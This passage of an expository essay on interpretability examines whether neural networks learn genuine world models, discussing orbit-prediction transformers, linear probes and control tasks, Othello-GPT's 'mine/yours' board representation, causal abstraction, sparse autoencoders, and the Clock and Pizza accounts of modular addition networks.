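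The experiment changes one human choice and keeps the orbits the same, so the difference in the table must come from the context length. But the probes don't fully justify the names "Newtonian" and "Keplerian". Liu and colleagues report no scores for untrained networks. With only two positions as input, even random weights might produce activations from which a linear probe can read the force fairly well. They also did not intervene on the encoded force to test whether the network uses it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes such a test on a transformer trained on taxi routes. When researchers overwrote the encoded location of the taxi, the network chose the right move for the new location in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted random locations.

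The properties of the ellipse describe the shape of the orbit but not the planet's timing, so they do not amount to a full Keplerian theory either. In a separate experiment in *Physics 2*, Liu (2026) trained a transformer on motion around a circle. After a while, its predictions still lay close to the circle but jumped around on it.

Two positions also do not strictly force a network to use Newton's method. They determine the velocity, and the position and velocity determine the ellipse. In the same units, with $v$ as the speed, the longer half-axis $A$ follows from

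$$\frac1A = \frac2r - v^2.$$

A network could calculate the ellipse from this and similar formulas and continue along it. Using the acceleration instead takes much less computation, as long as the time step is short. For the smallest and most elongated orbits in the data, the step is too long near the Sun. At closest approach, the term $a\,\Delta t^2$ is 4, while the whole orbit is only 1 unit long. The network must be computing something more complicated there.

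For the same reason, a context of two would not have fixed the original experiment, in which half the sequences had six-month steps. Earth is on the opposite side of the Sun after six months. If it was at −1 AU and is now at +1 AU, the rule puts it at −6.9 AU next, but it actually returns to −1 AU. The stars in that experiment also had different masses, and with a single planet, it takes three positions, not two, to work out how strongly the star pulls. Liu and colleagues avoided both problems by using one short time step and the same sun for every orbit.

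### Whether locality is a generic assumption

Liu and colleagues describe the short context as a minimal assumption, the intuitive idea that simple local rules, rather than a complex history, govern nature. In this form, it is about as generic as smoothness. It applies equally to heat spreading through a metal bar and ink spreading through water.

However, a context of two positions is a more specific choice. One snapshot is enough to predict how ink spreads in still water, because the present concentrations determine how fast they change. Predicting a planet's motion takes two positions because forces change its velocity, which is a central part of Newton's theory. In Aristotle's physics, a force determines how fast something moves, so one position would be enough. Liu and colleagues say they chose a context of two because Newton's equation has this form.

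Someone who did not know Newton's theory could still have arrived at a context of two by experiment. A planet's speed can't be worked out from a single position, so networks with a context of one would predict badly, and those with a context of two would do much better. A researcher who wanted the shortest history that still gives decent predictions would therefore choose two, while one who wanted the best predictions would choose a hundred and find ellipses. The generic assumption that leads to Newton is a preference for short histories, even when longer ones predict better.

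The inverse-square law came from the orbits, not from the short context. If a spring had pulled the planets towards the centre, the acceleration would have grown with distance, and the same network would have had to compute that instead.

The choice of coordinates also helped, because the assumption that the future depends only on the last two positions holds only in some coordinates. Liu and colleagues put the Sun at the origin, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's own position. If they had recorded the position of Mars relative to Earth, as in SciNet's data, the acceleration would also have depended on where Earth was, and two observations would not have been enough.

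### Newton's laws of motion as architecture

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had already recovered the law of gravity with a graph network that had much more of Newton's theory built in. A graph network represents each body as a point and each pair as a connection between two points. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had noted that the parts of such a network correspond to forces and to their addition.

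Lemos and colleagues built in the following:

- For each pair of bodies, a small neural network computes an interaction from the line between them.
- The interaction on one body is equal and opposite to the interaction on the other, which is Newton's third law.
- The interactions on each body add up, and dividing the total by a number belonging to that body gives its acceleration, which is Newton's second law.

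Lemos and colleagues did not specify the masses or how the interaction depends on distance. They trained the network to predict accelerations from 30 years of positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). Symbolic regression on the learned interaction then returned Newton's formula. The learned masses differed from the true ones by an average of 9%. When they replaced the small neural network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The estimates were worst for bodies such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons and barely affect anything else. The same problem makes the planet masses unobservable in the data of Vafa and colleagues.

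Lemos and colleagues emphasise that new theories cannot be discovered without "*some* constraints, inductive biases, or other assumptions". They also mention smaller choices that helped, such as using a logarithmic scale for distances, which makes an inverse-square law a straight line. Their position data come from NASA's HORIZONS system, which calculates positions from a model of gravity fitted to observations, although they describe the data as real observations. The result is therefore closer to recovering a law from a very accurate simulation than from raw telescope readings.

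The context of two is a modest assumption compared with this, but the result is also more modest. Liu and colleagues got a quantity that a probe can read, and they had to know in advance to look for a force, whereas Lemos and colleagues got a written formula and the masses.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried ways of helping a transformer that keeps the bins and the long context. In one version, they also trained it to predict each body's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Across five training runs with different seeds, the average squared error of its long forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU. A control trained to predict a quantity that changes along the orbit had an average error of 2.0, but the angular momentum version had a lower error in only three of the five runs, so the benefit of choosing a conserved quantity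 is uncertain.

Their results on force are more relevant to the original failure. They fine-tuned each network on 25 force values per orbit and measured how well the predicted direction matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means a right angle on average. The plain transformer scored 0.34. A version that predicts positions relative to the star, and also learns how its activations change as a planet moves, scored 0.54, although its original training included no forces or masses. Even 0.54 is low for a force that always points straight at the star. Both results come from a single training run.

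### Two true accounts of the same orbits

For one planet and one sun, Kepler's account is as true as Newton's, although the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* describes learning the "veridical world model", apparently meaning Newton's. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, while Liu and colleagues calculated the force step by step. Nobody could tell from the orbits which method had produced them.

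Sometimes better data can decide between two accounts. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, point out that gravity and a spring can produce identical motion on a single circular orbit. At a fixed distance $R$, a spring of strength $k$ pulls as hard as gravity if $kR = GM/R^2$, where $M$ is the Sun's mass. An elongated orbit distinguishes them, because the Sun is at a focus of the ellipse under gravity and at its centre under a spring force. No orbit of a single planet can distinguish Kepler's account from Newton's, because both describe the same motion.

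One could instead say that a network has discovered whichever account it uses. Suppose a passing star briefly disturbs a planet, which then settles into a new ellipse. A network that fits a single ellipse to the planet's last hundred positions would predict badly until most of the old orbit had dropped out of its context. A network that calculates the force would recover almost immediately, whatever its context length. Neither team reports such a test, and the result would not show whether the network's method is the better theory. In a post about the same work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu notes that people can predict the path of a flying ball without knowing Newton's equations.

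The usual reason for preferring Newton's theory is that it also covers cases where Kepler's fails. The planets pull on one another, so their orbits are not exact ellipses. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune by calculating what could be pulling Uranus off course. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism will likewise work in situations unlike anything in its training data.

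The Newtonian network probably would not correctly predict orbits around a sun of different mass or with a second planet present. All its training orbits had the same sun in the same place, so the force it encodes depends only on the planet's position. It has no input for the sun's mass or for a second planet, and nothing in its training showed that forces add. The graph network of Lemos and colleagues can include an additional planet because its designers built in the rule for adding forces.

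## What a probe shows about a representation

The names "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" for the two orbit networks depend on linear probes. When a linear probe predicts a category instead of a number, such as a word's part of speech, it computes one weighted sum of the activations per category and converts the sums into probabilities:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Each row of $A$ holds the weights for one category. The softmax function exponentiates the sums and divides each exponential by the total of the exponentials. Researchers fit $A$ and $b$ to labelled examples and leave the network unchanged.

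If a linear probe scores well on examples it wasn't trained on, then a weighted sum of the network's activations can recover the quantity. This doesn't show that the network uses the quantity or divides up its domain the way the labels do.

### Two quantities in one activation

Suppose one activation in a network equals the radius $a$ of a planet's circular orbit. Planets at 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 AU from a star like the Sun have periods of 1, 1.31, 1.66, 2.02 and 2.41 years, because the period in years is $a^{3/2}$. Linear probes fitted to this activation score an $R^2$ of 1 for the radius and 0.998 for the period. A researcher who tested only the period would probably report that the network represents orbital periods.

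Data from a second star can separate radius from period. Around a star four times as massive, the same five orbits take half as long. If the researcher adds these orbits and fits both probes again, the radius probe still scores 1, but the period probe falls to 0.42. But the researcher must already suspect that the activation might contain something other than the period to run this test.

### Control tasks

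To measure how much of a task a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model of 2018. They then replaced the 45 parts of speech with random labels. If "cat" happened to draw label 17, it kept label 17 in every sentence. Grammar is useless for this control task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

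$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with the large hidden layer is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it learns arbitrary labels almost as well, so we can infer little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

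Critics doubt that random labels are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same label in the control task, so the best learner for the control is one that only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that looked highly selective on other tests still scored 74% on random labels. The paper attributes this contradiction to an assumption that the activations contain nothing that helps with random labels, which is false if they identify each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, so that memorising raises the count.

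Selectivity measures how much a probe can memorise, but it does not distinguish between two correlated quantities. In the planet example, the activation is the radius, yet the probe for the period would be highly selective, because a straight line could not fit random periods assigned to many different orbits. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), therefore goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

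A probe can score well by detecting a quantity correlated with its target, and ruling this out requires a control designed for that quantity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would still work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, which rules out position as the whole explanation but doesn't rule out correlated quantities that nobody suspected.

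### Black and white squares

The best-known dispute about probes concerns a transformer that predicts moves in Othello. Placing a disc flips every line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, so a square can change colour many times during a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only lists of squares such as "E3, D3, C4", with no board, colours or rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

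They then fitted probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error across the network's layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, with one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the network does represent the board, but in a way that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

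Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with the same weights, but replaced the labels black and white with "mine" for the colour of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. A linear probe then identified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. With the old labels, a linear probe reached 75.0%, and even a more powerful nonlinear probe reached only 98.7%.

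The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ if black is to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc's colour, with black as $+1$ and white as $-1$, is then the product

$$c = m\,t.$$

A linear probe would need a weighted sum $\alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$ that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are both $+1$ or both $-1$. The probe's outputs for these two cases add up to $2\gamma$, and so do its outputs for the two white cases, but $2\gamma$ can't be both positive and negative. So no linear probe can read the colour from $m$ and $t$, but a probe with a hidden layer can, because it can multiply them.

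This also roughly explains the linear probes' scores. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty. A probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be correct about 76% of the time, close to the 75% measured by Nanda and colleagues and the 80% measured by Li and colleagues.

Li and colleagues correctly found that the network encodes the board, but they needed a nonlinear probe because of how they labeled the discs. The probe had to translate the network's encoding into black and white. Those labels were a natural choice, since the discs are black and white and anyone watching a game describes them that way. If they had tested only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would have meant the same thing, and a linear probe would have succeeded with either label.

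### Whether "mine" is the network's own category

The labels "mine" and "yours" were also a human guess. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains how someone might make this guess. To decide whether a move is legal, a player needs to know only which discs are their own and which are the opponent's. The paper's linear probes for these labels reached 90.8% accuracy in the first layer and 99.5% in the last. The guess could have failed, so its success is good evidence that the network's encoding depends on whose turn it is.

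Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the labels. Nanda and colleagues found that certain attention heads in the transformer attend only to every other move, some to those of the player whose turn it is and others to the opponent's, as one would expect if the network computes "mine" and "yours" directly. The untrained baseline is less helpful because their table lists its scores as 34 to 37%, below the 53% that a probe would get by always answering "empty". It's therefore unclear what the 99.6% should be compared with.

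Even a nearly perfect score doesn't determine what to call the quantity. The discs labelled "yours" could equally be called "discs of the colour just placed". These descriptions differ only after a player with no legal move has passed, so a researcher could test the probe on those positions to distinguish them, just as data from a heavier star can be used to separate radius from period. Another description, "discs of the player who is not about to move", applies to the same discs as "yours" in every position, so no test could distinguish the two.

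### Changing the activations

Researchers usually answer the objection that a probe finds only correlations with causal interventions. Li and colleagues picked one square in a game and adjusted the network's activations until their nonlinear probe read the opposite colour there. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves as errors. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the altered board, and the intervention reduced this to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

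The linear description made a simpler intervention possible. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the direction for "empty" to simulate removing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) sets out three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system uses the information for its task, and the state can be wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. The Othello interventions also test the other two, because they change the network's internal state to encode a false board, and the network then makes moves that fit that board.

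They still don't show that the board is all the network uses. Nanda and colleagues recorded the layer at which their probes first read all 64 squares correctly and the layer at which the correct legal moves first appeared. From about the 30th move on, the legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board. The network can perhaps find legal moves by a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board when few squares are empty. But interventions on the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors, so the network may combine several methods.

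### When the map contains the algorithm

Researchers have extended this kind of intervention into a test of whole algorithms, called causal abstraction. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a language model adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, computing whether to carry one, and adding the carry to the tens. The researcher runs the model on 27 + 64, which has a carry, and on 18 + 11, which has none, then copies the activations that encode the carry from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model's answer to 27 + 64 changes from 91 to 81.

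The carry is unlikely to be stored in just a few neurons, so researchers train an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates. They swap one coordinate between the two runs and use $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back into activations. Training adjusts $\phi$ so that the model's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

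Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. For every algorithm that solves a task, there is a map under which a network matches it perfectly, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all strings of text are;
- no layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations;
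- in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order;
- the network itself solves the task.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute from them whether there is a carry. Each possible answer has some activations that lead to it, so the map can then select ones that give the answer the algorithm requires. The map then implements the algorithm, whether or not the network does.

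In experiments, the problem extended even to networks that fail the last condition. Sutter and colleagues used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm checks the order of the names. Language models with random weights could not do the task, yet they matched the algorithm perfectly when the maps were nonlinear. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close.

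### Replies to the theorem

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In a task about whether pairs of objects are equal, the match for one algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tried stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps. They suspect the maps were too small. More importantly, a map they trained on sentences with one set of names failed when they tested it with other names. They conclude that generalisation should be central to such tests.

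*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* develops this reply. It compares the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object runs almost any program. The paper accepts that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map exists, but argues that this may explain very little. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by a general method should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. The paper cites evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

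This is a better criterion than the match alone because it rules out maps that work only on the examples used to build them. It still doesn't give a unique answer, since two maps might predict new cases equally well. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. Its example concerns grammar, and a version with two activations shows how it works. The first activation, $g$, is $-1$ if the subject of a sentence is "man" and $+1$ if it is "woman", and the network ignores it. The second, $n$, is $-1$ for singular subjects and $+1$ for plural ones, and the network writes "are" when $n$ is positive. A reversible linear map turns the pair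 $(g, n)$ into $(g, n-g)$.

"The man" has $g = -1$ and $n = -1$, so its new coordinates are $(-1, 0)$. The researcher replaces the first coordinate with the value from a sentence about a woman, giving $(1, 0)$, and converts back to $g = 1$ and $n = 1$. The network now writes "are". Changing the gender seems to change the verb only because the map connected two activations that are unrelated in the network.

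Something similar may happen with the carry in real addition. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, the researchers found a linear map that controlled the tens digit as the carry should. But when they removed the two directions the map used, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random directions left accuracy at 99.1%. Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't normally rely on those directions to add.

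The Othello interventions are less open to this criticism. An alignment map is trained on the outputs it is supposed to explain, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained their probe only to read the board. Editing activations along the probe's directions changed the model's moves to fit the edited board, although the probe was not trained to produce that effect.

### Searching without a target

A sparse autoencoder looks for structure in a network without labels. Like other autoencoders, it rebuilds its input, in this case a list of activations $h$ from the network under study. But it uses many more latent variables than there are activations, and a penalty keeps most of them at zero for any one input. In a common version, the rebuilt activations are

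$$\hat h = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i \qquad (f_i \ge 0),$$

where $c$ is a constant list and each "feature" $i$ has a direction $d_i$ of length 1 and a strength $f_i$. The objective is

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

Nobody has to suggest labels such as black, white or mine in advance, but the method assumes that the network builds its activations by adding directions together and that only a few of them matter at a time. People also choose the number of features and the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty.

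These assumptions can decide which features appear. Suppose a network encodes colour in one activation, with red as $+1$ and blue as $-1$, and shape in another, with circle as $+1$ and square as $-1$. With the features red, blue, circle and square, a red circle, at $(1, 1)$, needs two features of strength 1, for a total of 2. With the features red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, it needs only one, of strength $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. Both sets rebuild every input perfectly, so the second has the lower penalty, even if the network always uses colour and shape separately afterwards.

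In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only 30% of them appeared in both runs. They found similar instability in three language models, although one older type of sparse autoencoder was more stable than a popular newer one. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

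Most of these features do not reappear when only the random seed changes. This is a milder test than changing the variables or objective, because the seed is not a human choice. The features that fail it could still be real, since two runs may find different real features if the model has far more than an autoencoder can hold. The 30% that appear in both runs are better candidates for discovery, although they may reflect assumptions that both runs share.

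Naming the features also brings back human categories. Usually a person or another language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on Othello-GPT found a feature for "the disc on C4 is mine". About half of its strongest examples would have a black disc on C4, and the other half a white one. Someone who didn't check whose turn it was might well dismiss the feature as meaningless. If all the examples happened to come from black's turns, that person would call it "C4 is black".

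### Features as theoretical entities

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, since researchers can't see either and must posit them to explain what they do see. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain networks by their internal causal mechanisms. Its researchers have an advantage over physicists because they can measure every activation exactly and repeat any experiment. But this settles little, since the two Othello teams had the same weights and still disagreed about the form of the representation.

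Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless think there is something definite to find, because in their view a network that generalises contains its own explanation, in the form of computations on learned representations. They count a researcher's explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, and agreement on the final outputs is not enough. This usefully excludes an algorithm that produces the right moves through different steps. But the researcher has to translate a step such as "this disc is mine" into activations before comparing the two, and the theorem about alignment maps shows that an unrestricted translation can make almost any algorithm match. The definition needs a restriction on translations, and any choice of restriction is a theory of how networks encode information.

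A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), asks what makes one explanation better than another and uses the answer to compare interpretability methods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and think the whole field depends on it. Othello-GPT supports the conjecture only in part, because "mine" and "yours" are easy to understand, but researchers still don't know how the network finds some of its late moves before it has computed the board state.

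## Rival descriptions of networks that do modular and group arithmetic

The orbit networks received coordinates that someone had chosen, and Othello-GPT received moves in a game that people designed. The inputs to networks trained on modular addition contain much less human framing. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 20 + 50 modulo 59 is 70 − 59 = 11. Researchers give the network each number as an arbitrary label, usually a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the number. All pairs of labels are equally different, and shuffling the labels among the numbers would not change the training problem. A language model, by contrast, receives numbers in decimal notation, in sentences that people wrote.

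If the numbers appear in some order inside a trained network, that order must come from the table of sums. Researchers still choose the network's design, its objective and the method of analysis. But they know the right answer for every possible input, so they can check a description of the network more strictly than they can for other tasks. Even so, they have published several rival descriptions of nearly identical networks.

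### Addition as rotation

One way to add modulo 59 is to place the numbers around a circle, with 360/59 ≈ 6.1 degrees between neighbours. The number 20 is at 122.0 degrees and 50 is at 305.1. Their angles add up to 427.1 degrees, and subtracting a full turn (360 degrees) leaves 67.1, which is the position of 11.

The numbers can also go around the circle in a different order. If each step from one number to the next covers 17 places instead of one, 20 is at 274.6 degrees and 50 is at 146.4. These angles add up to 61.0 degrees after subtracting a full turn, which is the new position of 11. The number of places per step is called the frequency. Modulo 59, all 29 different frequencies, not counting mirror images, give correct sums.

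Nothing in the table of sums favours one frequency over another. If we rename every number $t$ as $17t$ modulo 59, all the sums stay correct, because $17a + 17b = 17(a+b)$, but an arrangement with frequency 17 now has frequency 1. The frequency is therefore arbitrary and must be determined by something other than the data, such as the random starting weights.

### Five frequencies out of 56

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It soon got all its training sums right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

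To find out how the network added, they used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any list of 113 numbers can be rewritten as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies, so finding waves doesn't by itself show how the network adds. Surprisingly, the network's embeddings had noticeable strength at only six frequencies, whereas a random list would have had some strength at all 56. Only five of the six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered in later parts of the network.

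They concluded that the network adds by rotation, in three steps:

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of their angles $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for frequency $k$.
2. Attention and a layer of neurons combine these into the sine and cosine of the two angles' sum, by trigonometric identities such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$.
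3. Each candidate answer $c$ gets a score, called a logit, made up of terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. Every term is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

Terms of this form for the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million logits.

Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the error significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest had only made the predictions worse. Restricting the neurons' output to the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies halved the error, while removing those directions made the network worse than random guessing.

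The rotations depended on the training objective, which included weight decay, a pressure that steadily shrinks all weights. Without it or some similar pressure, the networks did little more than memorise sums and never generalised from their limited data. Weight decay contains no information about circles or sums, so it is a generic assumption, like smoothness.

Rotation also appears in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator on modular addition, using pictures instead of labels. When each number was always represented by the same picture, the generator developed periodic features and combined them using the same trigonometric identities.

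### The same labels under multiplication

The description of a network trained on modular multiplication depends heavily on the analyst's choice of waves. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that such networks use all the frequencies equally, which made the networks' method look quite unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) calls this result an artefact of using waves that suit addition.

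Multiplication modulo 7 shows why. Multiplying by 3 over and over, starting from 1, gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. If we place the numbers around a circle in this order, we can multiply by adding positions. The number 2 is two steps from the start and 6 is three steps, so their product is five steps from the start, at 5. This is correct, since $2 \times 6 = 12$ and $12 - 7 = 5$.

A smooth wave around this circle looks jagged when we list the numbers in their usual order. By a classical result in number theory, the sine and cosine of one such wave, taken together, have exactly the same strength at every ordinary frequency except zero. An orderly network can therefore appear to use nearly every ordinary frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* used the waves that suit multiplication instead, and found that only a few were needed and that the neurons fell into clear groups by frequency.

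The order of the numbers around the circle changed with the table, even though the labels were equally arbitrary in both tasks. The comparison therefore also answers the possible objection that networks tend to arrange numbers in a circle in counting order regardless of the task.

### Clock and Pizza

Networks that represent numbers as points on a circle may add them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always weighs both inputs equally. They concluded that the first adds angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and named this method the Clock. They proposed that the second uses a new method, the Pizza.

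The Clock requires multiplying numbers that depend on $a$ by numbers that depend on $b$, and attention can do this. The Pizza only requires the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, much like finding the right slice of a pizza. The two methods give different logits:

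$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The sum of 20 and 50 is a hard case for the Pizza algorithm. At frequency 1 the two numbers are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is very close to the centre and the extra factor is only 0.027. At frequency 17 the factor is 0.44, so a network that uses several frequencies can still get the right answer.

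Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas by keeping one circle at a time in the constant-attention network. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas differ by a single factor, the Clock formula would explain about 80% even in a perfect Pizza network. Researchers who had tried only the Clock formula might well have accepted it, much as a probe for orbital period scored 0.998 on an activation that held the radius.

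Other measurements separated the networks. In a Pizza, a small change to either input should affect a logit in the same way, because only the inputs' midpoint matters. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. With three circles kept, the ordinary network got 100% of the sums right and the constant-attention network got 91.4%. The constant-attention network's errors depended on the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts.

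### A disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network from Zhong and colleagues and examined the input to each neuron's fixed function, grouping the neurons by frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points for all pairs $(a,b)$ filled a disc, a shape previously associated only with the Pizza.

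A short calculation explains the disc. Earlier work had found that, to a good approximation, a first-layer neuron receives

$$\cos(w_k a + \varphi_L) + \cos(w_k b + \varphi_R),$$

where $\varphi_L$ and $\varphi_R$ are shifts that differ from neuron to neuron. If both shifts equal the same number $\varphi$, this becomes

$$\cos\varphi\,\big(\cos w_k a + \cos w_k b\big) - \sin\varphi\,\big(\sin w_k a + \sin w_k b\big).$$

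Every such neuron therefore receives a weighted sum of the same two numbers, the coordinates of $E_a + E_b$. If the two shifts are unrelated, the neurons together depend on four numbers, the sine and cosine of each angle. The points then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where one angle gives the position around the ring and the other the position around the tube.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the torus when they joined the two embeddings end to end and fed them to a network without attention. Adding the embeddings before feeding them in produced the disc instead, so the shape depends partly on how people combine the inputs. When the design adds the embeddings, the disc follows directly from the circle. The disc was less inevitable in the network with ordinary attention, because attention could have treated $a$ and $b$ differently.

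The disc is a flattened torus. The sum of two points on a circle determines which two points they were unless they are exactly opposite, which never happens modulo an odd number. Flattening therefore loses only the order of the points, which doesn't affect $a+b$.

Hundreds more networks with different seeds gave the same result, and ordinary and constant attention were nearly indistinguishable. This is strong evidence that the neurons in both designs start from the same information, but it doesn't show that the rest of the computation is the same. Later weights can turn the same disc into different logits, and Zhong and colleagues did measure such a difference. The 95% fit in the network modulo 113 also suggests logits closer to the Clock formula, since a pure Pizza would have allowed only about 80%. Whether the two networks share an algorithm depends on whether we compare the neurons' inputs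 or the whole computation.

### Remainders without factors

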